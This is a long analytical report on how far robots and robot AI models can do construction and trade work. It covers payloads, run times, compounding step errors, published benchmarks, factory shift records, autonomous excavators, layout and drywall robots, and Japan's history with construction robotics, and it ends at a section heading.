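Heavy work is a problem for humanoids, but not for all machines. A 6-meter length of ordinary 4-inch steel pipe weighs nearly 100 kilograms, so even people lift it with a hoist or a partner. Each of MASCOT's arms can carry up to 20 kilograms, and the largest industrial arms can lift 2,300 kilograms. The G1 humanoid is meant for much lighter loads. An industry analyst quoted by Understanding AI recalled that a year or two ago, it could carry a box of a couple of kilograms for about five minutes before it overheated.

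Fastening can also take a lot of force. JET's operators tightened the tile bolts to 8 newton-meters, about as much as a firm twist of a screwdriver. A 16-millimeter steel bolt, a common size on pipe flanges, needs roughly 200. With a half-meter wrench, that means pulling with the weight of about 40 kilograms. The Sharpa Wave's fingertip sensors measure up to 30 newtons, the weight of about 3 kilograms, which suggests that its makers designed it for lighter work, though that isn't the limit of the hand's strength. With a powered wrench that braces itself against a neighboring bolt, the robot only has to put the wrench in place.

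Running time has improved but is still short. The G1 can now work for 5 to 15 minutes but must then stop for 10, so it would spend 33% to 60% of a shift working. Unitree builds the G1 to be cheap, and other humanoids may do better.

A robot's reach depends mostly on what carries its arm. The G1 is about 1.3 meters tall, so it would need a lift to reach ceiling pipes, as people do. JET's booms are up to 15 meters long.

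Dust and water can also damage robots. Drilling concrete and grinding steel produce fine grit that wears out joints and gets into electronics. Engineers rate protection against dust and water with a two-digit code. IP65, for example, means that a machine keeps out all dust and withstands jets of water. Manufacturers already sell sealed industrial arms for foundries, so sealing a robot is ordinary engineering. But sealing a joint tends to trap heat, which would make a humanoid's overheating worse.

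### Which body for which job?

The main argument for humanoids is that factories were built for people. A robot with legs and arms can in principle use the same stairs, ladders, tools and access panels, and one design could do many jobs. But a walking robot falls over if its motors lose power, and Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 meters away from a full-sized walking robot. Doubling a robot's height multiplies its weight by about eight, and the energy in a fall or a flailing leg rises at least as much. Agility Robotics still keeps its working humanoids inside safety enclosures. Electricians and pipefitters sharing a ceiling space with such a robot could not stay 3 meters away.

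For work at height, an arm mounted on a lift seems better than a humanoid standing in the basket. The arm can't lose its balance when a drill pushes back, and it can draw power from the lift. But the lift needs a fairly clear floor, so a humanoid would have the advantage on scaffolding or a ladder.

In cramped spaces, the best body for a robot depends on the opening it has to fit through. A humanoid takes up about as much room as a person, so it can use a walkway or hatch made for people. To get inside a machine, a thin arm with a camera near its tip would usually be better. JET's boom reaches in through a narrow port, but its operators can plan a safe path because they have detailed models of everything inside, which a mechanic opening a damaged pump does not have.

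Machines with a hoist and tracks or wheels are better suited to heavy loads. MASCOT can carry a 200-kilogram winch, so its arms only have to guide the part while the winch takes the weight, as when a person sets a valve with a chain hoist.

Single-purpose tools are best where the same joint recurs many times. A machine that clamps onto a pipe and welds around it holds itself steady, so the person or robot placing it needs little dexterity. But each machine does only one job, and someone has to position it. A general robot carrying several such tools could be a good compromise, and it would need much less dexterity than a robot using a mechanic's ordinary tools.

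Brooks and Binder describe fairly similar robots. Brooks expects that within 15 years the machines people call humanoids will mostly have wheels, up to three arms, and often grippers or suction cups instead of fingers. Binder thinks "somewhat-humanoid" bodies could do most installation and repair.

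## How reliable and fast must a robot be to finish a long job?

A robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will usually fail at a 200-step job if nobody corrects its mistakes. The same robot can be useful if it or a nearby worker catches most of those mistakes. Slowness is less of a problem because a robot can work through the night, but many robots are so slow that even a 20-hour day doesn't make up for it.

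### How errors compound

Take a robot installing a run of conduit, the tubing that protects electrical cables. Suppose it needs 200 steps to measure, cut, bend, join and fasten the pieces. If each step succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the others went, and the robot can't fix a mistake, its chance of completing all n steps is

P = p^n

If each step succeeds 99% of the time, P is about 13%. At 99.9%, P is about 82%. GR00T 2 averaged 95% on short tasks after five demonstrations, and that success rate per step would make P about 1 in 28,500.

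Now let the robot recover from some of its mistakes. If r is the share of failures it catches and fixes, a step goes wrong for good with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), so

P = [1 − (1 − p)(1 − r)]^n

If a robot succeeds at 99% of steps and fixes 95% of its failures, one step in 2,000 fails permanently, and the robot completes the run about 90% of the time. A robot that makes a tenth as many mistakes but can't fix any completes the run less often.

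A 95% recovery rate is optimistic but not absurd. The reasoning model that NVIDIA added to GR00T 2 recovered very roughly 80 to 93% of the toy assemblies that would otherwise have failed. At an 80% recovery rate, the conduit robot would finish 67% of its runs. Checking also takes time. *Reasoning on Call* (2026) describes a system that calls a reasoning model only to repair a failed step or revise the plan, because frequent calls cause delays and cost money.

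A person can also fix the robot's failures. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, a 200-step run has two failures on average. If an electrician can fix each one in ten minutes, finishing the run takes about 20 minutes of the electrician's time. The robot has only a 13% chance of finishing unattended, but a contractor might still be quite happy with it.

The robot has to stop and ask for help at the right moment. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) warns that each movement can look reasonable while small errors build up, until it is too late to recover safely. The paper discusses calling a person when uncertainty in the model's output is high, or when a step is known to need precision, such as inserting a part with little clearance.

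### What the formula leaves out

Some failures go unnoticed. A robot might scrape a cable's insulation while pulling the cable through the conduit, and the finished run would look fine on camera. The fault might appear when someone switches on the circuit, or a year later. If 5% of the failures in the example go unnoticed, about one run in ten contains a hidden defect. A building with 1,000 such runs would have about 100 defective ones, some behind finished ceilings. Electricians leave hidden defects too, so a contractor would need to know both defect rates before deciding whether to trust the robot or the electrician.

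The robot itself can have defects that a short trial would miss. Agility Robotics' chief technology officer told Understanding AI that after thousands of steps, several robots began falling over when they crouched. A circuit board in the leg had been flexing, and crouching eventually pulled a cable loose. The fault was hard to find because straightening the leg pushed the cable back in.

The formula also assumes that one step doesn't affect the next. In practice, a slightly wrong bend makes the next joint harder to make. *Habilis-β* (2026), a paper from Tommoro Robotics, reports that models with high success rates in single trials can get worse quickly when they repeat a task. Each attempt leaves the robot and the objects in slightly different positions. Ordinary training recordings stop at the first success, so they rarely include those positions.

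When mistakes share a cause, more runs can be perfect than the formula predicts. For example, a robot that misreads one drawing may ruin every run on that floor and none on the others. The bad floor would still be very expensive. Steps also differ in difficulty. A robot that does 199 steps flawlessly but fails half the time at threading a cable around a corner will finish at most half its runs.

### How much work a slow robot does

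Robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, according to Rivière and Denain's *Where Autonomy Works* (2026), a report for Epoch AI. They argue that speed isn't the main obstacle because a robot can work 20 hours a day. In that time, a robot that takes five times as long as a person would do 4 hours' worth of a person's work, or half an eight-hour shift.

Interventions reduce that, so the last two columns below subtract five minutes of a person's help for every hour the robot runs, or 100 minutes a day.

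| Times slower than a person | Work done in 20 hours | Share of one worker's shift | Work left after help | Share after help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.7 hours | 83% | 5.0 hours | 63% |
| 5 | 4.0 hours | 50% | 2.3 hours | 29% |
| 10 | 2.0 hours | 25% | 0.3 hours | 4% |

Working 20 hours a day fully makes up for a robot's slowness only if the robot takes no more than 2.5 times as long as a worker, and robots that fast are outside Rivière and Denain's typical range. A robot that does a quarter of a worker's job may still be worth buying if it is cheap enough or if no worker is available. But the slowest robot in the table saves almost no labor when it needs regular help.

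A robot five times slower than a person does 12 minutes' worth of a person's work in an hour, so it saves labor only if it needs less than 12 minutes of help in that hour. In a one-hour test on a real logistics task, Tommoro's model ran for an average of 137 seconds between interventions, or about 26 interventions an hour. If such a robot were five times slower than a person, each intervention would have to take less than half a minute for the robot to save labor. Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which Tommoro used for comparison, needed help every 46 seconds. These results date from February 2026, and the factory robots described below do much better.

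How much slower robots are than people also depends on the job. Rivière and Denain report that Physical Intelligence's robots took about five times as long as a person to fold a towel, at least ten times as long for jeans, and about twenty times as long for a T-shirt that started inside out. Awkward work in the trades will probably be toward the slow end.

Twenty working hours a day is a generous assumption. Most humanoids run for only two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*. Agility's target for its next Digit is more than 20 working hours a day, according to *Digit v5 Humanoid Robot Targets 20-Hour Workdays With Rapid Charging* (Ticong, 2026). An arm plugged into the mains doesn't have to stop to recharge, but it may still have to stop when the site closes for the night, and someone has to be there to help it. A robot that is five times slower than a person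 and works the same eight-hour day does a fifth of the person's work.

### Epoch AI's ratings

Rivière and Denain rated what autonomous robots could do in February 2026 on a five-level scale. For each task, they assessed the best robot of any shape on its reliability, speed, cost and ability to transfer skills.

| Level | Meaning | A task at this level |
|---|---|---|
| Early research stage | Robots have shown only fragments of the task | Assembling IKEA furniture |
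| Significant limits in lab | Robots have shown individual skills under severe constraints | Inserting small objects precisely |
| Validated in lab | Robots can do most of the task fairly reliably in controlled settings | Sorting packages on a conveyor |
| Pilot deployment | Robots do the task in real use, within a limited area or scope | Delivering food |
| Production deployment | Robots do the task commercially and have proved their value | Picking varied items in a warehouse |

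For furniture, the robot had to build a model it had not trained on, taking no more than four times as long as a person. The closest attempt found was a Berkeley robot that held planks in place while a person drove all the screws, and the last plank had special handles for the robot to grip.

Demonstrations of precise insertion were better. Robots had put earphones into their charging case, turned keys and threaded shoelaces, usually three to five times slower than people. A ByteDance robot threaded laces through eyelets 83% of the time, one of the few published success rates. But no robot had shown it could do the same with a different lock or shoe.

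Robots were well ahead in warehouse picking. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, moves items from books to bags of candy at close to human speed and calls a person in the rare cases it can't handle. Roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time, and possibly 99.9%. Vulcan works in an area closed to people, and items reach it in standard storage pods.

This contrast is why they name transfer as the main bottleneck. A success rate measured in a demonstration applies only to the objects and location used there. Warehouse operators can keep both fairly constant, so a robot that transfers poorly can still be useful to them. If the task never changes, a purpose-built machine will usually outperform a robot that has learned that one task. General robots are therefore most valuable where conditions vary, but their success rates are also least certain there.

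Rivière and Denain single out construction sites because builders can't arrange them around a robot in the same way. In the conduit example, a robot might reach 99% per step on the floor where engineers trained it and 95% on the next, where the brackets are different and other trades have left materials in the way. That drop would cut its chance of finishing unaided from 13% to almost nothing. The construction robots that Rivière and Denain found in use mostly handled single steps, such as demolition, bricklaying or surveying.

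### What has changed since February

Package sorting has improved the most. In February, Figure's humanoid took about four times as long as a worker. In May, its successor lost a ten-hour sorting contest to an intern by only 192 packages out of nearly 13,000. ProPakistani (2026) reports that the robot averaged 2.83 seconds per package and the intern averaged 2.79, even with a bathroom break. According to Noqta (2026), Figure also livestreamed three of the robots taking turns at a conveyor for more than 200 hours and handling about 249,560 packages.

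A critic quoted in Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream* saw the robots place packages with the barcode facing the wrong way and knock one off the belt. The critic also pointed out that the robots did only a small part of a sorting job. Figure ran the test itself, and not in a customer's warehouse. "Validated in lab" therefore still fits, but the speed gap on this task has nearly closed.

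The furniture rating now looks about one level too low. GR00T 2 and its reasoning model can carry out a multi-step toy assembly and recover from dropped parts, although toys are much lighter and simpler than a dressing table. The rating for precise insertion is probably still right. General models improved quickly on precision tasks in the fall, but mostly in simulation.

Adapting a robot to a new task now takes less training, since some models can learn a short task from one demonstration. But some robots in commercial use still need training for each new object. Understanding AI visited a Chinese pharmaceutical warehouse where a Galbot robot took about 40 seconds to fetch each box. Galbot said that newer installations are twice as fast, and that the robot needed five minutes of training for each new product. A contractor could easily spare five minutes to train a robot on each new type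 of bracket, but not on every individual bracket.

In early 2026, *The One Nine Thesis* (Rintamaki, 2026) suggested that robots could handle objects at human speed and with 90% general reliability by the end of the year. Robots have reached human speed on a few repetitive tasks, but their general reliability is still well below 90%. On RoboDojo's hardest real-robot tasks, the best model finishes one attempt in ten. Even 90% would be too low for the trades unless robots could recover well from mistakes, because a robot that completes each step 90% of the time would get through 20 steps without a failure only 12% of the time.

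### Long shifts and long jobs

Factory robots can now work whole shifts, and some run for days. AgiBot's G2 loads tablets into test equipment at a factory in Nanchang, China, taking 19 to 20 seconds each time. IIoT World (2026) reports more than 140 hours of continuous operation, with a success rate above 99.9% and downtime below 4%. At that speed and success rate, a robot fails on average at most about once every five and a half hours.

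Other results vary widely, and nearly all of them come from the companies involved:

- A robot made by PIABOT Robotics completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error at an electronics manufacturer, according to Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). On another line, it cut the time to tap holes in seat-belt parts from a worker's 18 seconds to as little as 12.9.
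- Xiaomi's humanoids sorted car parts for a full eight-hour shift. Their success rate rose from 90.2% in March to 98% in July, as Maxam (2026), in *Xiaomi's humanoid robots complete a full 8-hour shift at its EV factory*, reports. Xiaomi would not say how many parts they sorted, according to Neely (2026), in *Automation exception logs (robotics)*.
- A wheeled humanoid at a Siemens factory in Erlangen, Germany, moved 60 totes an hour with a success rate above 90%. Siemens' *Robotics & Embodied AI* lists more than eight hours of uptime but only "more than 30 minutes" of continuous autonomy, so uptime doesn't mean time without help.

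An error-free shift is good evidence that a robot is reliable, but it doesn't prove that the robot never fails. As long as the task stays the same, N attempts with no failures give 95% confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/N. For 2,283 attempts that is 0.13%, which would give the robot at least a 77% chance of completing 200 such tasks in a row.

Car factories require similar reliability. In its trial at BMW's South Carolina plant, Figure aimed to place more than 99% of sheet-metal parts correctly, with no interventions in a shift and 84 seconds per cycle, according to its *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. At a 99% success rate, about four cycles would go wrong in a ten-hour shift. A Figure humanoid now moves components at the plant, but a BMW logistics executive said in August 2026 that "they're still slower than humans", according to Carscoops'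 *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

These records measure endurance on repeated short tasks, so they are weaker evidence about long jobs. If a robot drops one package, it can still deliver the next. Rivière and Denain report that Dyna Robotics' system folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no interventions, so about five napkins were badly folded. In a conduit run, each step builds on the ones before it, so five bad steps could mean tearing out the whole run.

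Factory robots also stay in one place long enough to justify a long setup. Engineers took 36 hours to integrate AgiBot's robot into the tablet line, which is little time if the robot then stays for a year. A robot on a building site may have a new workplace every day or two.

AgiBot tested robots in a less predictable setting in November 2026, when six of them worked for 24 hours in a Shanghai convenience store with real customers. Gasgoo's *AgiBot's Convenience Store Test* (2026) reports 1,730 completed tasks. The listed deliveries, coffees, hot meals, restocking rounds and cleared tables add up to 1,047. The remaining 683 equals the number of customers served, so the total probably counts greeting or serving a customer as a task. AgiBot judged that two of the six robots had failed. One was too passive at restocking, and the other drifted off its route and left the store. According to Neely,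 the second robot had come to a full trash bin it couldn't get around, and building sites have many similar obstacles.

Robotics companies and researchers use "long" for much shorter tasks than a tradesperson would. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* presents four minutes of unloading and reloading a dishwasher as long-horizon autonomy. In *TriPilot-FF* (2026), a "long-duration" autonomous task is folding a T-shirt and carrying it in a basket to a shelf, which takes about a minute and a half. One of the long tasks in *From Rollout to Reset* (2026) is opening a drawer, putting a lemon inside and closing it.

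Ten minutes is near the upper end of the task lengths companies now report. In August 2026 Skild AI said its S1 model could learn tasks of up to ten minutes from a single video. Memory is one limit on longer tasks. Robot sensors can produce a terabyte of data a day, far too much for a model to process at once, so developers have to compress it. Physical Intelligence's latest model at the time could remember up to 15 minutes, partly by turning what it had seen into text. An electrician has to remember for hours, for example to know in the afternoon which circuits are still live from the morning.

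Théophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, told Understanding AI he isn't worried about long tasks. He thinks robotics companies should build skills that last five to ten minutes and leave the planning to general AI models. The plan and its records could then be text, which general models handle well. Understanding AI objects that people often learn something during one step that changes the rest of the plan. For example, a pipefitter who feels that an old support is loose will stop hanging pipe from it and rethink the route. A planning model could do the same, but only if the model moving the arm detected the loose support and reported it.

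## What can robots do on a construction site today?

Robots on construction sites can dig and load earth, print floor plans, tie reinforcing steel and finish drywall. People still do nearly all the work of putting up a frame and closing in a building, and they usually have to set up the robots and move them around. Excavators have made the most progress, and in August 2026 some began paid work with nobody in the cab.

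### Excavators without operators

Bedrock Robotics, founded in San Francisco in 2024 by a team that included former Waymo engineers, makes a kit that turns an ordinary excavator into an autonomous one. Equipment World's *Autonomous Construction Equipment Startup Bedrock Robotics Lands $80M in Funding* describes a rack on the cab roof that holds eight cameras, GPS, lidar (which measures distances with laser pulses) and inertial sensors (which track how the machine tilts and turns). A computer in the cab processes the data. Bedrock says the kit takes less than a day to install and doesn't permanently change the machine.

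A site manager sets the plan for the job, and a machine-learning model then interprets the excavator's surroundings, plans each movement and carries it out. The model has to coordinate the rotating body, boom, arm and bucket, and every scoop changes the ground it has to interpret next, according to Move the Needle's *Bedrock Robotics raises $600 million as autonomous excavators enter paid service* (2026). Bedrock trained the model on tens of thousands of hours of fieldwork. At one site, the American contractor Sundt Construction had several experienced operators teach the system, because each digs a little differently.

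Small errors in digging also don't build up as they would in a run of conduit. If the bucket comes up half full, the next scoop can pick up what it missed.

*Bedrock Robotics' first operator-free excavator deployments take off* (Oitzman, 2026) reports that Bedrock's first operator-free excavators went to three projects: a water treatment plant that Sundt is building in Nevada, a 1.2-million-cubic-yard job with Zachry Construction, and a Texas site where Champion Site Prep is moving several million cubic yards. The excavators clear earth, make rough cuts and fills, and prepare the ground for foundations. Each machine monitors its own progress and calls a person if it gets stuck. It stops when someone comes too close and restarts by itself once the area is clear. In August, Bedrock was using only new excavators that it had fitted out at its headquarters, but it expected to be running on contractors'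 machines by the end of the year.

The cubic-yard figures are for the size of the projects. The Rundown's *Bedrock’s autonomous excavators target construction’s operator shortage* points out that Bedrock has not established how much of that earth its robots have moved. The company says its machines are approaching human productivity and rarely need remote help, but nobody outside the company has confirmed either claim.

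On an earlier job, a 130-acre factory site in the Southwest, Bedrock's excavators loaded 65,000 cubic yards of dirt into trucks driven by people, according to ENR's *Bedrock Robotics Excavators Remove 65,000 Cubic Yards of Dirt on Southwest Project*. The contractor, Sundt, planned to move about 700,000 cubic yards in all, and its project manager said the robots made up about 10% of the equipment use there. RoboticsTomorrow's *Bedrock Robotics Announces Supervised Autonomy Testing on Active Construction Sites* describes this as a supervised test, which took place before the operator-free work began.

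A mid-sized excavator loading trucks might move 250 cubic yards an hour. At that rate, one machine would dig 65,000 cubic yards in 260 hours, or about three weeks on Sundt's schedule of 12 hours a day, seven days a week. The test therefore shows that the robots can do useful work on a real factory site, but it gives little evidence about whether they can keep up with people.

Removing the excavator's operator also saves only part of the crew's labor. If one excavator keeps four trucks busy, the crew falls from five people to four, not counting any remote supervisors. Bedrock plans to have excavators, bulldozers, trucks and graders work together, which would save much more labor. Investors seem to expect Bedrock to succeed. In October they invested $600 million at a valuation of $4.1 billion, up from $1.75 billion in February (Dina, 2026, *Bedrock Robotics raises $600M at a $4.1bn valuation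 for robot diggers*).

### Printing the layout

Before crews can put up walls or hang pipe, someone has to mark the positions on the floor. Two workers can do this by hand, locating points with a surveying instrument and snapping chalk lines between them. A layout robot drives across the floor and prints the lines and labels from the digital drawing. The consulting firm Korn Ferry reports that a robot from Dusty Robotics takes a couple of days to do layout that can take skilled workers weeks.

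An independent test of a competing robot found a much smaller difference. *Assessment of Traditional and Robotic Approaches to Interior Construction Layout* (Caputo, Ammar and Johnson, 2024) compared HP's SitePrint robot with a manual crew, each laying out the same small room three times. The robot took 23.5 minutes to print the plan, 13% less than the 27 minutes the crew took to mark it. But setup took more than 15 minutes for the robot and 8 for the crew, so the whole job took 39 minutes with the robot and 35 without it.

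The room was only 9 square meters, and the researchers expected the robot to do better in larger spaces. If working time grows in proportion to area, the robot would break even on time at about 20 square meters per setup. On a very large floor it would save close to 13% of the time, far less than turning weeks into days. The difference may be because Dusty's robot is faster than HP's, or because Korn Ferry had especially complicated layouts in mind.

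The robot looks better if the aim is to save labor. Two people working for 35 minutes use 70 minutes of labor, while one operator with the robot would use 39. At the $22.29 hourly wage the researchers cite, the labor saved is worth about $11.50. HP's fee for the room was $19.74, so the robot would have cost more than it saved there unless the crew's hourly wage was considerably higher.

The printing robot was not clearly more accurate than the manual crew either. Two prints of the same plan differed by up to 6.35 millimeters, which was also the tolerance the crew had to meet. But a robot can print the plans of several trades, including text, in one pass, which might prevent some mistakes later.

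### Foundations, frame and outer walls

For foundations and slabs, the most developed robots tie reinforcing bars. TyBOT, made by the American company Advanced Construction Robotics, travels on a gantry above a flat mat of bars, finds the crossings with a camera and ties them. Ironworkers still have to place the bars and tie enough of them to hold the mat in shape. If placing takes half the hours, a tying robot can save at most the other half, however fast it is. TyBOT has mostly worked on bridge decks, which are long, flat and open. A factory's ground slab can be similar, but pits, columns and upright bars would get in the gantry's way.

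Robots do much less of the work on the frame, which crane operators and ironworkers still put up. The Japanese contractor Shimizu has developed robots that weld beams, haul supplies and install ceiling panels. But CREtech's *Japan Wants Robots to Help Build Its Skyscrapers* puts the labor for a 30-story office tower at about half a million worker-days, a figure that has changed little over the years.

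The best-known machine for building outer walls is SAM100, which spreads mortar and lays bricks along a straight wall while a mason smooths the joints and builds the corners. It costs about $500,000, and most contractors rent it or pay for it as a service, according to a guide from the software company Projul. It takes a long time to set up, so it makes most sense on large masonry jobs such as schools, hospitals and warehouses. It would be of little use on a typical chip fab or data center, which has walls of metal or precast concrete panels.

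### Drywall and ceilings

Canvas makes a robot that sprays joint compound over the seams between drywall sheets and sands it smooth. People hang the sheets beforehand and finish the places the robot can't reach. The large American contractors Suffolk, DPR, Webcor and Turner have increased their use of tools such as Canvas's and Dusty's robots, according to BD+C's *Contractors increasingly view construction robotics favorably* (2025). Repeat use suggests that the robots are worth having, though it doesn't show how many hours they save.

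Hanging the boards is harder to automate. In 2018 Shimizu demonstrated the Robo-Buddy, a robot that picked up a board with suction cups, used sensors to position it and bolted it in place. A worker doing the same job holds the board up with one arm and his helmeted head, keeps the bolts in his mouth and fastens them with his other hand (Claims Journal, 2018). The robot spares people this unpleasant job. It suits towers, where the same work recurs on every floor, and might also suit factories with large, uniform ceilings. Overhead drilling, a related job, matters more for pipes and cable trays than for ceilings.

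### Solar farms

Solar farms are about as structured as outdoor construction sites get. Crews install the same panel on the same kind of rack thousands of times, on open land with few other trades around. Contractors have automated several parts of the job separately, though people still do the wiring. ENR reports that the engineering company Bechtel has used autonomous excavators from Built Robotics to dig trenches on solar projects in Texas, and autonomous pile drivers elsewhere. On a project in western New York, small autonomous loaders made by Moog brought panels to the installers as needed. The power company AES has a robot called Maximo that lifts panels onto their racks.

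Building a chip fab involves far less repetition outdoors, but many factories and data centers now come with their own solar farms, so these machines could help with the power supply even if they never enter the building.

### Teaching a robot to install a panel

Most of the machines above do one job that engineers chose in advance. A robot foundation model could let one arm learn many jobs from demonstrations. *Sample-Efficient Robot Skill Learning for Construction Tasks* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in simulation, with arms that had to pick up and install a flat panel.

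Researchers fine-tuned two of Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action models to control a robot arm. In one task, the arm moved a panel from a desk to a stand. In the other, it lifted a panel from the ground and inserted it into a tilted frame. Each model made 50 attempts, with the panel starting in a slightly different position each time.

| Scene | Model | Demonstrations | Picked up | Placed | Aligned |
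|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Desk | π0 | 100 | 60% | 44% | 32% |
| Ground | π0.5 | 200 | 100% | 96% | 80% |

The results were much better in the ground scene, although it was meant to be harder. The newer model probably explains much of the improvement, but that scene also had twice as many demonstrations and a different arm, so the experiment can't show how much each change mattered. A third model, OpenVLA, failed every attempt in both scenes. It had no wrist camera, which made it hard to line up with a thin panel, and its movements were less smooth.

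The researchers also trained a small network with a form of reinforcement learning that started from 100 demonstrations. It picked up the panel every time, but the panel was always in the same place. The network also received the panel's position and the contact forces as inputs, whereas the vision-language-action models had to find the panel in camera images. Making the network robust took extra work, because the researchers had to add random noise during tuning. They reported no installation results for this network, so the comparison covers only picking up the panel, which is the easier half of the job.

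The advantage of the vision-language-action model is that a contractor could move it to a new task with new demonstrations instead of new programming. But its 80% success rate at alignment is too low for unattended work. If it could not recover from failures, the robot would install ten panels in a row only about 11% of the time, and the simulation left out wind, dirt and bent frames. A repeat of the panel test today would probably go better, because these models are now old and newer ones such as GR00T 2 learn short tasks from far fewer demonstrations.

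### Why a fast robot can save little time

*Safety, quality, schedule, and cost impacts of ten construction robots* (Brosque and Fischer, 2022) found that robots on 12 projects could cut repetitive site work by 25 to 90%. The fastest worked 2.3 times as fast as the usual method, according to a summary in Construction Executive's *Robotics Boost Construction Efficiency*, but a person still had to oversee the robot in 80% of cases.

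Suppose two painters need 40 hours to paint one floor. A contractor brings in a robot that sprays 2.3 times as fast as the pair and can reach 80% of the surface. Moving the robot and setting it up takes 45 minutes for each of the floor's ten areas, and the robot also waits a total of four hours for other trades to clear the way. One painter stays with the robot throughout, then both painters do the remaining 20% by hand.

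| | Elapsed hours | Hours of labor |
|---|---|---|
| **Two painters by hand** | **40.0** | **80.0** |
| Robot spraying | 13.9 | 13.9 |
| Moving and setting up | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Waiting for other trades | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Painting the rest by hand | 8.0 | 16.0 |
| **Total with the robot** | **33.4** | **41.4** |

The robot shortens the job by only about 16%, compared with the 57% its speed suggests. Labor falls by nearly half, mostly because one painter can work elsewhere while the robot is on the floor. If the other painter could also leave while the robot sprayed, labor would fall to 27.5 hours, but the job would finish no sooner. To shorten the job further, the contractor would need fewer setups, a robot that reaches more of the surface, or painters who do the corners while the robot is still working.

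Other trades delay a painting robot more than they delay a human painter. If electricians are using a room, a painter can often work around them or start next door, while a robot may need the whole area clear for safety. Even when a robot saves hours on painting, the building may not open any sooner. If the flooring crew is booked for the following Monday, they won't start earlier because the painting finished on Thursday instead of Friday.

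### What happened to Japan's construction robots

Japan's large contractors faced high labor costs and a shortage of skilled workers, and in the late 1970s they began to invest heavily in robots. The first robot, in 1983, sprayed fireproofing. By the 1990s the contractors had developed more than 100 types, each for a single task such as finishing concrete, inspecting tile or placing wallboard (Potter, 2021, *Japan's Skyscraper Factories*).

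Many of the robots did their own task very efficiently. But crews spent a lot of time setting them up and taking them down, and the robots couldn't get into narrow spaces. Safety rules kept people away from them, which held up other work. When a robot did finish early, another part of the project often became the bottleneck.

The contractors responded by changing the site to suit the robots. They enclosed the top of a tower in a temporary factory, with automated hoists to bring in prefabricated parts and robots to weld the columns. When they finished a floor, jacks raised the whole factory to the next one. Companies used such systems at least 60 times, and nearly all saved labor, typically 20 to 70% depending on the task.

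The savings in time were smaller. Shimizu's system shortened construction by about 15%, while another company's saved no time on an eight-story building because it took so long to set up. The contractor Kajima calculated that its version would pay for itself after about eight buildings, which would take at least 20 years. Engineers were slow to learn what to improve because each building took months or years. By 2021 Potter could find none of the systems still in use, although Shimizu continued to develop construction robots.

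*A Japanese view on the role of automation and robotics in next generation construction* describes two more obstacles: architects did not design buildings with robots in mind, and it is an open question who should own and maintain the machines.

Today's robots can detect obstacles and adjust to them, which should solve some of the problems that earlier robots had. Better AI could also let a robot set itself up and move between rooms. But robots will still have to wait for other trades and deal with narrow gaps. In a single large factory, unlike in Japan's office towers, a robot may be able to work on the same floor for weeks between setups.

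This history also helps explain why excavators are ahead. An excavator moves itself, needs little setup, and can dig in one area for a long time. Few other trades are on the site during digging, and the foundations can't start until the earthwork is ready, so time saved on digging is more likely to shorten the whole project.

### How many contractors use robots?

The construction technology company BuiltWorlds surveys contractors about robots every year. *Construction robotics sentiment improves as usage dips* (Construction Briefing, 2025) reports that the share using robots or automated machinery fell from 65% in 2024 to 46% in 2025, while the share rating their company's robotics efforts as good or better rose from 74% to 95%. Audrey Lynch, who wrote the survey report, attributed the fall in use to fewer short trials and more repeated use on real projects. The ratings may have risen even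 if the robots didn't improve, because contractors were judging their own companies' efforts and some disappointed companies may have given up on robots.

Contractors' use of robots rose again in 2026, but BuiltWorlds' figures for the increase conflict. BuiltWorlds (2026) reports that 79% of contractors used robots to some degree, up from 29% in 2025, although its earlier figure for 2025 was 46%. BuiltWorlds' *2026 Annual Equipment & Robotics Benchmarking Report* (2026) describes a rise of nearly 45%.

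Based on a more detailed breakdown, the correct sequence is most likely 65%, 46% and 67%. In 2026, 32% of contractors had only tried robots, 19% used them selectively and 16% used them regularly, which adds up to 67%, about 45% higher than 46%. The share that had only run trials rose from 12% to 32%. If these figures are comparable, use beyond trials barely changed, from 34% to 35%, and nearly all the growth came from companies trying robots out.

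Most of this use isn't trade work either. BuiltWorlds' *2026 Equipment & Robotics* (2026) lists layout at 45% and scanning or documenting the site at 35%, with every other use at 6% or less. The British contractor McLaren, for example, is using Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots to photograph its sites and compare the work with the digital model (Stanton, 2026, *McLaren Construction deploys autonomous robots on its sites*). No company in the BuiltWorlds survey called robots a standard part of its operations. Companies most often cited accuracy as a reason for using them (39%), while only 16% cited lower costs and 13% cited meeting deadlines.

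## Can robots install wiring, pipes and ducts?

Robots can drill the holes for hanging pipes and cable trays, and machines can weld a pipe joint after a person has lined it up. People still do nearly everything else inside the building, from hanging conduit to pulling and connecting cable. In the forecast for Intel's Ohio fab, the trades that do this work made up nearly three quarters of the peak workforce, so progress in automating it would matter more to fab construction than better excavators.

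Machines do much better in a workshop than on site. The table rates each step of one electrical job and one pipe run in both places. "Deployed" means that robots or automatic machines do the step in paid work, "piloted" means that companies are trying it on real projects, and "laboratory" means that researchers have studied it. "Not shown" means that no robot seems to have done the step in public.

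| Step | In a workshop | In the building |
|---|---|---|
| **Electrical job** | | |
| Read positions from the drawing | Deployed | Deployed |
| Drill overhead holes | – | Deployed on a small scale |
| Drill floor holes | – | Piloted |
| Set anchors and hangers | – | Anchors only, in elevator shafts |
| Bend conduit | Deployed | Not shown |
| Mount conduit | Laboratory | Not shown |
| Pull cable | – | Not shown |
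| Strip and terminate wires | Deployed | Only outdoors, on power lines |
| Test circuits | Deployed | Not shown |
| **Pipe run** | | |
| Cut | Deployed | Not shown |
| Fit and align | Deployed for simple joints | Not shown |
| Weld | Deployed | Deployed, with a person at each joint |
| Pressure-test | Deployed for single pipes | Not shown |

### Drilling ceilings and floors

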